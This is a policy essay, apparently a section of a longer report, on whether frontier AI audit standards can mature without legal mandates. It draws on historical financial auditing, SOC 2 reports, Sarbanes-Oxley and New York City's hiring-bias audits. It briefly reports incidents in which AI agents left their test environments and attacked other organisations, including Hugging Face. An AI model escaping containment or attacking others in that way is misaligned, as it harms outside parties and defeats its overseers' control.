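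The small number of frontier developers also weakens one of the incentives that kept early auditors honest. An accountant with a hundred clients has good reason to refuse an improper request from one of them, because a scandal could drive away the rest. Illinois can't count on five developers to reward independence as hundreds of public companies apparently did before 1934.

Carter's case against government auditors is weaker for AI, because he was talking about a large staff of officials auditing companies in every kind of business. But he also argued that the best people would not leave private practice, and that is probably a bigger obstacle today.

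Financial records have no real equivalent in AI. In double-entry bookkeeping, an accountant enters every transaction in two places, so many mistakes leave the books out of balance. Many transactions also leave a record with someone else. If a company claims that a customer owes it $10,000, an auditor can ask the customer to confirm the debt. When an AI developer skips a safety test, no books go out of balance, and usually no outsider is expecting the result.

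Even so, balanced books did not expose the fraud at McKesson & Robbins, where staff had invented both the goods and the customers. The remedy was to get evidence from outside the company's records, and AI auditors can do the same without an equivalent of double-entry books. For example, a large safety test uses computing power, so if a developer rents its servers, an auditor could ask the cloud provider whether they were running when the test supposedly took place. This would make a fictitious test harder to hide, though it wouldn't show whether a real one was any good.

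The Columbia finding that companies bought audits without a mandate is also a poor guide to what AI developers will do. Companies gained from hiring an auditor because investors who distrusted their accounts could refuse to buy their shares. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may be neither customers nor shareholders of its developer, so they have no purchase or investment to withhold. A developer may still want an audit to reassure business clients or insurers, but it has less reason to pay for one that thoroughly examines harm to third parties.

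In 1938 investors and the SEC could see roughly what had gone wrong because someone could count the missing goods, so the institute knew which checks to require. If an AI auditor skips a biological weapons test, there may be no loss to trace, and legislators can't reasonably wait for a catastrophe to learn which check auditors should have made. They could instead have a second team repeat part of each early AI audit and publish what the first team missed.

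## Whether audit standards can mature without required demand

Most public companies in the United States had an auditor before Congress required one, so audits can spread without a mandate. Critics of the Illinois law would like AI auditing to grow the same way, with developers buying audits because they benefit from them and standards developing through that work. Whether this can happen depends on who gains from a frontier audit and whether they can tell a good audit from a bad one.

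### Who would pay for a frontier audit

Investors are the oldest source of demand for audits. If lenders charge a developer 0.1 percentage points less on $1 billion of debt because of a $500,000 audit, the developer saves $1 million a year and recovers the cost of the audit in six months. An insurer might refuse to cover a developer, or charge it more, until an outsider has examined its safeguards. A developer facing a lawsuit could use an audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

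Business customers can also insist on outside checks. Someone at a multinational consulting firm told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the firm had asked a company it worked with to get certified. The process was demanding, but the certificate helped that company do business with the consulting firm's competitors too.

These buyers mostly pay to protect themselves. A bank that buys a chatbot wants to know whether it will leak customers' data, but has little reason to ask how the developer's staff use an unreleased model.

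Liability also covers harm to strangers, but a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 million. A $6 million audit that halved the risk would reduce expected damage by $25 million but the company's expected loss by at most $2.5 million, so a company that considered only its own money wouldn't buy it.

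The example leaves out developers' concern for their reputation and their leaders' wish to avoid causing a disaster. Both clearly affect what developers do, since they already let outsiders test their models when no law requires it. But these motives may not be strong enough to get developers to pay for an audit that takes months and might delay a release.

### Why the demand may not produce good standards

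Every developer and auditor can use an audit standard, whoever paid for it. Suppose a good audit method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. It would be worth $20 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone. Five companies can agree to split the cost more easily than five hundred, and frontier developers already have an industry body through which to do it. But companies that pay for a standard will expect a say in how demanding it is. Someone else could pay instead, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed an independent clearinghouse to provide funding and accreditation.

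Buyers also find it hard to judge the quality of an audit. If investors react the same way to a careful report and a superficial one, a developer has no financial reason to pay for the careful one. A mandate doesn't solve this, since a developer that needs only a signature may choose the cheapest auditor. A developer that volunteers for an audit to persuade a sceptical lender at least has some reason to choose a demanding auditor. The difficulty of judging quality is therefore a better argument for checking auditors' work than for forcing developers to hire them.

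Auditors' dependence on the companies they examine is a problem with or without a mandate. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so they could keep working with them, CalMatters reported. METR had recently investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigation used about $400,000 of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. The model was from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

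That sum is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire audit would cost at their lowest level of assurance. A nonprofit that had to pay it might not have investigated. An evaluator can't plan its next investigation around a donation that the company may not repeat, though the gift doesn't show that METR was lenient with OpenAI.

### What practitioners say about demand

In July 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a joint study with the Center for Democracy and Technology on how AI assurance might become a profession. The researchers interviewed 15 people with experience in AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. They asked what assurance was meant to achieve, what an outside profession could contribute and what it would need to work well.

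The interviewees overwhelmingly named regulation and market forces as most likely to create a profession. Two said that without regulation and liability, companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance. Someone who works on certifying auditors wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027, which would leave a couple of years to build up the field, and thought companies would keep better records if they expected a check every year.

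Others are more confident that the market will create demand for audits. One claimed that audited AI systems performed better, which would eventually make companies want audits without being required to get them. That would be a strong argument if there were data to support it, but there are none, and the claim comes from someone who works in auditing.

The clearest examples of existing demand came from banks, healthcare and manufacturing. One interviewee said auditors were finding plenty of work there because those industries are already heavily regulated and take fewer risks. The same person expected large companies to want AI assurance even where no law required it, partly because they feared fines or losing access to a market. So some seemingly voluntary demand depends on other laws, and a frontier developer subject to fewer of those laws would have less reason to seek assurance.

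The interviews also revealed obstacles that a mandate alone wouldn't remove:

- People agreed that the field needed shared standards, but not on who should write them. Several suggested their own organisation.
- An interviewee who audits AI complained that a company could satisfy parts of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, with either a tiny effort or an enormous one.
- Some credentials showed real ability and others just looked nice, another said, and it was hard to know which was which.
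- Experienced practitioners saw little need for a certificate. The researchers warned that one might even become a sign of inexperience.

A law that requires audits can create demand for them and still leave little room for the specialists who might develop better methods. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to have audits, and one auditor thought its requirements were so hard to meet that most of the market had gone to the four biggest accounting and consulting firms.

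Most interviewees doubted that they could count on regulation, given the political mood in 2025. That judgement is out of date because Illinois has since passed its mandate. The study is more useful on what practitioners think blocks demand, though many of them would gain from having more clients, a possible conflict of interest that the researchers acknowledge. The researchers spoke mainly to people who provide or shape assurance, so it would take interviews with developers to learn why they do or don't buy it.

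### The British plan to build a profession first

The British government is trying to create an AI assurance profession without requiring anyone to hire its members. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out plans to convene a consortium of professional and standards bodies. In its first year, the consortium was to develop a voluntary code of ethics, help produce a skills framework, and work out what information auditors need from their clients. An £11 million fund would support new assurance methods, and its first round would open in spring 2026.

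The government considered certifying individual practitioners, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It preferred certifying practitioners, but wanted to settle which skills were needed before setting up any scheme. It thought the market was too immature for the other two options. Certifying a process now might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and could make it harder for firms to change their methods as understanding improved. Few existing standards were suitable as a basis for accrediting firms.

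The British AI assurance market is weaker evidence of voluntary demand for frontier audits than its size suggests. The government counted 524 companies employing about 12,500 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It said this contribution could grow to £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI came down. But the figures cover AI assurance of every kind, so they would include a firm that checks hiring software for bias and has never examined a frontier model. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts the number of specialised AI assurance companies at around 80.

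In the same roadmap, the UK government said that the quality of what these companies sell was unclear, and that no nationally accredited body issued any of the existing AI assurance certificates. It cited a World Privacy Forum report that found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Buyers in this billion-pound market therefore did not yet have a reliable way to tell good assurance from bad.

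The plan is weakest on access to company information. The government recognised that companies may refuse to give auditors information because they want to protect trade secrets or prioritise commercial work. It plans to develop best-practice guidelines and later explore how to put them into effect. Until then, companies can still refuse information to even well-qualified auditors. The £11 million fund is also small for frontier work. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, it might pay for a few years of high-assurance audits of a single developer.

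Fourteen months after the roadmap, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in how Britain manages AI safety. One gap identified in its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee praised the work of the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the institute access to new models before release. The report is weak evidence about whether the roadmap will eventually work, because the committee was judging the whole national framework and a profession takes longer than fourteen months to build. It is better evidence that the roadmap has not yet brought frontier developers under independent scrutiny.

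### California's credentials without clients

California has gone further than Britain by putting rules for auditors into law, but it doesn't require developers to hire them either. Legislators considered a strong incentive to do so. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that under an early version, private organisations would have certified AI models as safe. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Mondaq reports that under the law Newsom signed, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case.

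The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to buy certificates, and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. When legislators removed it, they made lenient certificates less valuable, but they also gave developers less reason to get certified at all.

The two laws will produce some standards regardless of demand. AB 1405 specifies what an audit report must contain, including the audit's limitations, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and how it should fix any deficiencies. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Through SB 813's working groups on standards, the state in effect supplies the shared good that no single developer would pay for. But a working group can't find out whether auditors would apply a standard consistently until some have used it.

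Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, telling the agency to publish its criteria for independent verifiers by May 1, 2027. The agency must complete the main work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The laws have set deadlines but have not yet produced any auditors. California's auditors may get their first frontier clients through the Illinois mandate, because a developer that must hire an auditor for Illinois could prefer one with a California credential.

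The order also asked experts to recommend how California should strengthen its AI safety laws. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required audits. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of position to growing public alarm after several incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and attacked other organisations. Auditing had not yet matured when he asked whether to require it.

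California's November 18 report, written with advice from four experts, recommends that companies undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. CalMatters adds that the state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and should consider assigning them to evaluations so that developers no longer choose their own auditors. Assignment would do more for independence than licensing, because an auditor could criticise a company without worrying about being rehired.

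The experts suggest funding a public computing project with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. This works against their other recommendations because it would give developers another reason to prefer less thorough audits, unless the state also set how much work auditors had to do. With a 10% surcharge, a thorough $2 million audit would cost a developer an extra $200,000, while a quick $300,000 audit would cost only $30,000 extra.

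California's own advisers didn't think credentials were enough, which is a fair point in favor of mandates. But they reported two months after Newsom signed the laws, before the registry had opened, so they were predicting that voluntary demand would fall short, not observing that it had. The next governor may also have other priorities. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quoted doesn't mention audits.

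### The White House Accord

In the White House Accord of September 2026, six technology companies promised to use external auditors, but the accord doesn't specify what the auditors must test. One company could hire a laboratory for a week of biology questions, and another could commission a year-long examination of its internal controls. Both would have kept the promise, but readers couldn't sensibly compare the results.

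The accord could still create some demand. A company that has publicly promised to appoint an auditor will face awkward questions if it never names one, and six clients would be a substantial addition to such a small market. But as of December 2026, the companies have agreed only to have audits, not on what the auditors will examine, which criteria they will apply or what method they will use. If all six published the scope of their auditors' work, professional bodies would at least have something to standardise.

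### British company audits in the nineteenth century

Britain tried compulsory and optional company audits long before the United States legislated, and changed its mind more than once.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1844 | Required registered joint-stock companies to appoint auditors |
| 1856 | Dropped the requirement and put audit clauses in model rules that companies could change |
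| 1879 | Required audits of newly registered limited banks, after the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878 |
| 1900 | Required audits of all registered companies |
| 1947 | Required most company auditors to hold a professional qualification |

The first audit mandate, which Parliament passed in 1844, did little for standards. It didn't require auditors to be accountants, and they were often shareholders. Nobody had told them how to do the work, and most had no profession to learn it from. In Illinois, a weak reading of "demonstrated competence" could likewise let in auditors who are not much better prepared.

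Accountants did most of their organising while audits were optional for most companies. English accountants obtained a royal charter for their institute in 1880 and published auditing textbooks in the following years. Many companies kept auditors because their shareholders wanted audits. This is good evidence that a profession can build training and methods without a general mandate.

But while company audits were still voluntary, the law created other work for accountants. They earned much of their income from bankruptcies and from winding up failed companies, and separate legislation governed the accounts of businesses such as railways. The law creates no comparable work to support frontier AI evaluators.

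Judges developed some of the standards in cases about both compulsory and voluntary audits. In an 1895 case about a failed bank whose audit was compulsory, the Court of Appeal held that an auditor must use reasonable care and tell shareholders the truth about the company's position. A year later it considered the Kingston Cotton Mill Company, whose audit was voluntary. The manager had overstated the stock for years, and the court held that the auditors could rely on his figures because they had no reason to be suspicious.

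The second ruling made auditing more predictable but allowed auditors to leave out the check that would have exposed the fraud. In 1938, American auditors still did not have to count or observe inventory. Common practice can settle into a standard that suits auditors and managers better than the people who rely on the report.

Britain's 1900 audit mandate didn't quickly produce mature standards. Parliament took another 47 years to require qualified auditors, and British accountants adopted their first formal set of auditing standards in 1980. When no one is responsible for improving a mandate, standards can stay the same for a long time.

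### Security reports on service companies

A more recent audit market developed around companies that handle other companies' data. Businesses that outsource payroll or rent computing often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which a certified public accountant evaluates the supplier's security controls. No general law requires the report. Customers ask for it because a breach at the supplier could expose their data, and they can switch to another supplier if it refuses.

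Critics of AI audit mandates have no better example of a voluntary market producing usable standards than SOC 2 audits. These have all three layers of a mature standard: the AICPA publishes criteria for security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing, its attestation standards cover the evidence and the report, and only licensed accountants may sign.

Its origins are less purely voluntary, because the security reports grew out of a system that legal duties had already helped to pay for. In 1992 the AICPA issued an earlier standard, SAS 70, mainly to help accountants audit financial statements. If fifty companies used the same payroll supplier, one report on the supplier could save fifty auditors from each inspecting it. Many of those companies needed audited accounts by law, and the reports became even more useful in 2002, when Congress required listed companies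 to report on their internal financial controls.

Suppliers also misused SAS 70. They advertised that they were "certified" under it, as though this proved their systems were secure, when it concerned controls relevant to customers' financial accounts. Voluntary demand spread this misleading signal, and there were years of confusion before the AICPA corrected it, without a new law, by creating a separate report for security around 2011.

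A supplier still has considerable control over a SOC 2 report. The report must cover security, but the supplier chooses whether to add the other four subjects and designs the controls that the accountant tests. A purchasing manager who checks only that a report exists gives the supplier no reason to choose a careful accountant. But California may find the reports useful. Mondaq says the state must let companies reuse earlier audits where the requirements are substantially similar, and gives SOC 2 as an example.

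A report of this kind could work well for the frontier AI risks that customers worry about. Developers sell to thousands of businesses that want their data protected, and many of the controls an accountant can test for that purpose also protect a model's weights. Customers would be much less interested in whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon. One model evaluator told the Ada Lovelace Institute that labs have an incentive to present safety work as something done before a product launch, although catastrophic risks can also arise during internal development.

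### What voluntary demand has and hasn't produced

| Layer | Produced largely without a duty to buy audits | Not produced that way so far |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | General requirements for managing AI and for protecting customers' data | An agreed level of protection against catastrophic misuse |
| Methods | Textbooks, sampling, and ways of testing internal controls | Consistent use of costly checks that clients would prefer to avoid |
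| Who may audit | Professional bodies, exams and codes of conduct | A reliable way to stop auditors depending on the companies they examine |

Voluntary demand seems to work best when the loss an audit is meant to prevent would fall on the audit's buyer or on a customer who can walk away. It has done worse at getting auditors to run checks that cost the client money and mainly protect someone else. Critics of mandates therefore have a reasonable case that general AI auditing tools can mature without one, but a much weaker case for standards on catastrophic risk, where most potential victims buy neither the audit nor the product.

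Mandatory audits have a mixed record too. The British mandate of 1844 produced few standards, and the one of 1900 left a known weakness in place. In both countries, auditors improved their work most visibly when a professional body, a court or a regulator had to respond to a particular failure. A mandate makes such a response more likely because it gives more people a right to complain about a bad audit, but somebody still has to be responsible for responding.

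### What to watch for by the end of 2028

The Illinois mandate has already ruled out the cleanest test of whether audit standards can mature without required demand. If accountants publish guidance on frontier compliance audits during 2027, critics of the mandate could credit the market, and supporters could credit the approaching deadline. Both explanations would be reasonable, and the publication date alone wouldn't settle the dispute.

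Adequacy audits offer a fairer comparison, since no state yet requires them. If, by the end of 2028, several developers had paid independent firms to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, and at least two of those firms had adopted the same method, that would be strong evidence for voluntary demand. The evidence would be stronger still if a firm had criticised its client in a published report and the client had hired it again.

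California's voluntary credential will provide another test. If the state approves several verifiers and frontier developers hire them before any law requires it, voluntary demand can support a profession. If hospitals and banks give the verifiers plenty of work but frontier developers give them none, then demand exists mainly where the customer bears the risk. New Californian legislation could end this test early, so hiring in 2027 matters most.

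Supporters of the mandate expect disputes in the first Illinois audits to lead to common rules. If they are right, at least one professional or public body should have begun drafting such rules from real cases by the end of 2028. If five developers have instead bought audits that use five incompatible methods, and nobody has started to reconcile them, required demand will have created business for auditors but done little to improve their standards.

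## Whether early mandates freeze weak methods and produce checkbox compliance

Two American audit mandates began before auditors had much experience of the work, and they show what can happen to weak early methods. Since July 2023, New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software, the closest precedent in AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to report on listed companies' internal financial controls, and the first detailed standard for that work lasted only three years.

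New York provides strong evidence of checkbox compliance but only hints that weak methods become locked in. Sarbanes-Oxley shows that regulators can replace a poor method while the mandate stays in force.

### The metric New York City chose

Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which postponed the start twice while it rewrote its draft rules. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to calculate how often a tool selects applicants of each sex and each racial or ethnic group.

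The main result of a Local Law 144 audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

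Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that the auditor of such a tool finds the median score and calculates what share of each group scored above it. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get the impact ratio. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

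The median is a poor cut-off because employers set their own pass marks. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The required audit would report an impact ratio of 1 for women, meaning parity with men. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

DCWP specified the calculations but left much of the choice of evidence to auditors. Cen and Alur (2024) write in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors have to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They may also leave out data from certain periods if they disclose the choice. In *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), one auditor said that a firm acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

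### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants about their use of these tools. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

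These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer for which no audit was found might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or paid for one and then withheld it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

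Employers had good reason to hide an unfavourable audit, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the maximum fine for breaking Local Law 144, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers on a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Selective publication probably explains part of the difference, but the researchers could not prove it.

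### What an audit can leave out

By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. Some of the team work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but they have published their data and code so others can check the analysis. They concluded that an auditor could commit most of the faults they found while following the rules, and that only a small subset came from breaking them.

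The worst examples involved test data, which auditors may use when an employer has too little real data. One audit used a Python function to generate random scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores will show little bias whatever the real tool does, so the audit did not test the tool. Only 16% of the reports used test data, but reports based on real applicants had problems too. The rules let employers pool their data, and readers often could not tell how much of the pooled data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

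In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing information belonged to one group, an assumption they acknowledge is extreme. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

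Some companies nevertheless engaged in audit-washing by presenting the audits as proof that their tools were fair. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no bias influenced its candidate screening, but the public version didn't state how many applicants from each group the audit covered. A dashboard based entirely on test data marked every result green. One auditor said tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic information for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

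Some employers did publish unfavorable results, however. More than half of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An expert could learn something from these reports, but an ordinary job seeker probably could not. Wright and colleagues noted that auditors didn't even have to explain that a lower ratio means a more discriminatory outcome.

### What auditors said about the work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Two of the researchers also worked on the Cornell study, so the two projects are not fully independent. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but thought the law worked badly.

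Auditors had trouble getting data because employers were responsible for the audits, but software vendors often held the records. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex. The rules forbade guessing either, but auditors said that guessing persisted. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

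The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor was. Some did audits, some prepared clients for them, some advised clients on fixing their tools, and some certified other people's audits. Preparing and advising clients could bring in more money than the yearly audit. A few employers had an internal department do the audit and called it independent. One might expect this when legislators require audits without saying clearly who may do them.

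Auditors did see benefits in the law, which they said had prompted companies to document their systems and given staff outside the technical teams a reason to ask questions. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. An interviewee defended the law as a first attempt: "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". That defence is fair if a second attempt follows, but the interviewees had a commercial interest in further audit laws.

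### Which faults came from an immature method

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* reports that DCWP reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists poor complaint handling and inadequate reviews of the audits among the failings. DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt, two lawyers writing for employers, were still citing the report's findings as significant enforcement gaps.

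Critics of early mandates can cite Local Law 144 as a warning, but only some of its faults support waiting for better methods.

| Fault | Kind of fault | Would a settled audit method have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The median cut-off doesn't match how employers choose applicants | Method | Yes |
| Auditors need not analyse the effect of missing data | Method | Mostly, though applicants may still decline to give their race or sex |
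| Auditors can use invented applicants | Method and oversight of auditors | Yes, if someone enforced it |
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Scope | No |
| Employers owe the duty but vendors hold the data | Scope | No |
| An employer need not fix a tool with a bad result | Scope | No |
| No public body collects the audits in one place | Enforcement | No |
| The regulator waits for complaints and misses problems | Enforcement | No |

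Even with a perfect bias test, most employers could still have declared themselves exempt. The low number of audits is therefore evidence about scope and enforcement, and very little evidence about whether the method was ready. The contents of the audits are better evidence for the critics, because DCWP required a flawed calculation and auditors performed it.

Federal agencies had used the impact ratio for decades to examine hiring tests, and it worked reasonably well when an employer had one pass mark and a record of who met it. DCWP adapted it badly to software that scores people. Waiting for a recognised standard would not necessarily have prevented this, since a regulator may borrow a respected method from a related field. Auditors of frontier AI developers could make the same mistake when borrowing from financial auditing.

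Auditors applied even a simple formula differently. The rules compare each group with the most selected one, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because auditors differed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Mature criteria therefore require worked examples and somebody who can settle disputes, as well as an agreed formula.

The evidence of lock-in is thinner. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the categories the law required, although auditors could also have examined age or disability. They could compare 13 reports from 2023 with 2024 reports from the same employers or vendors, almost all of which kept the same auditor and type of data. But one year is too short to distinguish lock-in from ordinary habit.

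### A method that regulators replaced

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed. Section 404 of the act requires managers to assess whether their company's internal controls are good enough to prevent serious errors in its accounts, and it requires an outside auditor to report on those controls. A control might be a rule that the employee who approves a payment may not also enter it in the books.

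When the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required audits of internal control, companies had used a common framework for it since 1992, and large banks already needed a similar report. But nobody had done these audits for thousands of companies at once. Congress left the audit method out of section 404 and told auditors to follow standards from the PCAOB, which the same Act created.

The PCAOB adopted Auditing Standard No. 2 in March 2004, and the first large companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after November 15 that year. Auditors had to examine companies' controls in detail and give an opinion on management's own assessment of them. Many tested long lists of controls, including minor ones whose failure could hardly have caused a serious error in the accounts. Financial Executives International, which represents company finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies in early 2005 and put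 the average first-year cost at about $4.4 million. Its members wanted relief from these costs, but their complaint about wasted work had support from the PCAOB itself, which in May 2005 told auditors to use judgement about each client's risks instead of standard checklists.

That guidance came within a year of the first audits, and a new standard, Auditing Standard No. 5, followed in 2007. It required auditors to begin with the accounts most likely to contain a serious error and work down to the controls that mattered for those accounts. Auditors no longer had to give a separate opinion on managers' assessment, and they could rely more on what they had learned in earlier years and on work by the company's own staff. Section 404 still required the audit, so companies could not use the poor first method as a reason to stop.

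In a 2009 SEC survey, companies subject to the auditor requirement reported that their average yearly cost of complying with section 404 had fallen by 19%, from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million. Some of the drop probably came from companies getting better at the work with practice. *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing* (Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon, 2010) found that audit fees matched clients' risk of fraud more closely after the change, which suggests auditors had moved effort towards the companies that needed it.

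Researchers disagree about whether the audits were worth the money. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares did not have to comply at first, so Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of that line. He found that compliance made reported earnings more cautious but reduced the market value of small companies overall. His evidence comes from the years when the first standard was in force.

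*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that small companies exempt from the auditor's report between 2007 and 2014 saved $388 million in audit fees. But some of them failed to disclose weak controls, and the paper puts the resulting losses at $719 million in poorer operating performance and $935 million in delayed falls in market value. The two studies used different methods, so they don't prove that the 2007 standard made the benefits of the mandate exceed its costs, but they do make it unsafe to judge a mandate only by its first years.

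The first standard had encouraged too much testing, and auditors may also have cut testing too far under the second. PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits from the 2010 inspection round and found that in 46 of them the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on internal controls. The PCAOB could see this because it inspected auditors' files, which nobody was doing for bias audits in New York City.

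### How a method gets stuck

Lock-in usually begins with a reasonable decision by legislators to name in the statute what auditors should test for. An agency then specifies how to calculate it, and audit firms invest in software, templates and training for that calculation. If a researcher publishes a better test a few years later, adopting it would make some of the software worthless, force clients to collect new data and make results hard to compare with the previous year's. The firms with the most to lose have a reason to oppose the change, and the agency will consult those same firms.

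New York's Local Law 144 quickly gave one audit firm a stake in the existing rule. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their firm, Eticas, built to run the tests the law requires. Despite this investment, the paper sets out the limits of those tests and offers lessons for other legislatures. A firm with a broader method to sell may even gain from a stricter law.

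Early practices can also become entrenched without a mandate. Nonnecke (2024), in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*, warned that early AI risk assessments could set "well-intended but inappropriate precedents", and her example was companies' use of a voluntary government framework. A mandate makes a method harder to change, and how much harder depends largely on where the method is written down.

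| Where the method is written | Who can change it | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislators | The minimum groups a New York bias audit must cover | Legislators may not return to the subject for years |
| Agency rules | The agency, usually after public comment | The median cut-off | The agency may lack expertise or lose interest |
| Outside standard | A standards body, perhaps with a regulator's approval | The two Sarbanes-Oxley auditing standards | Auditors or their clients may gain too much influence |
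| Nowhere in law | Each auditor | SB 315 | Auditors may differ widely or copy the first large firm |

New York's metric was easy to change while it was still a draft. DCWP replaced a comparison of average scores with the median test before the duty began, although an auditor told Groves and colleagues that the switch caused delay and extra work. An agency can still change a metric easily after audits begin if it has staff who read the results.

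Letting each auditor choose its method avoids locking one into law, but if auditors use different tests, nobody can compare the results, and a client can choose the test it expects to pass. To get comparable audits, legislators have to accept some risk of locking in a method. An outside standard is a reasonable compromise because the body that sets it can revise it without a new law, as the PCAOB did.

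### Remedies and their weaknesses

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that creating fixed standards for AI audits is actively harmful. Developers change their models, how people access them and the tools connected to them, so a fixed standard soon goes out of date. In their example, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, image interpretation and a connection to an image generator within about a year. A safety audit standard suited to the original product would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023.

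Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that would keep updating audit methods and have auditors examine a developer's processes and safety culture as well as its finished models. This is the most promising answer to lock-in, because someone would have the job of noticing that a method had failed. But a board can also keep using outdated methods. It needs experts, many of whom will work for developers or audit firms, and Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that companies have captured standard-setters in other industries. Their case relies on comparisons with the bodies that oversee accounting, medicines and nuclear power, and no AI audit board has yet tested it. The Sarbanes-Oxley record supports their view that a board can revise its standards, though it also shows that a new board can get its first standard wrong.

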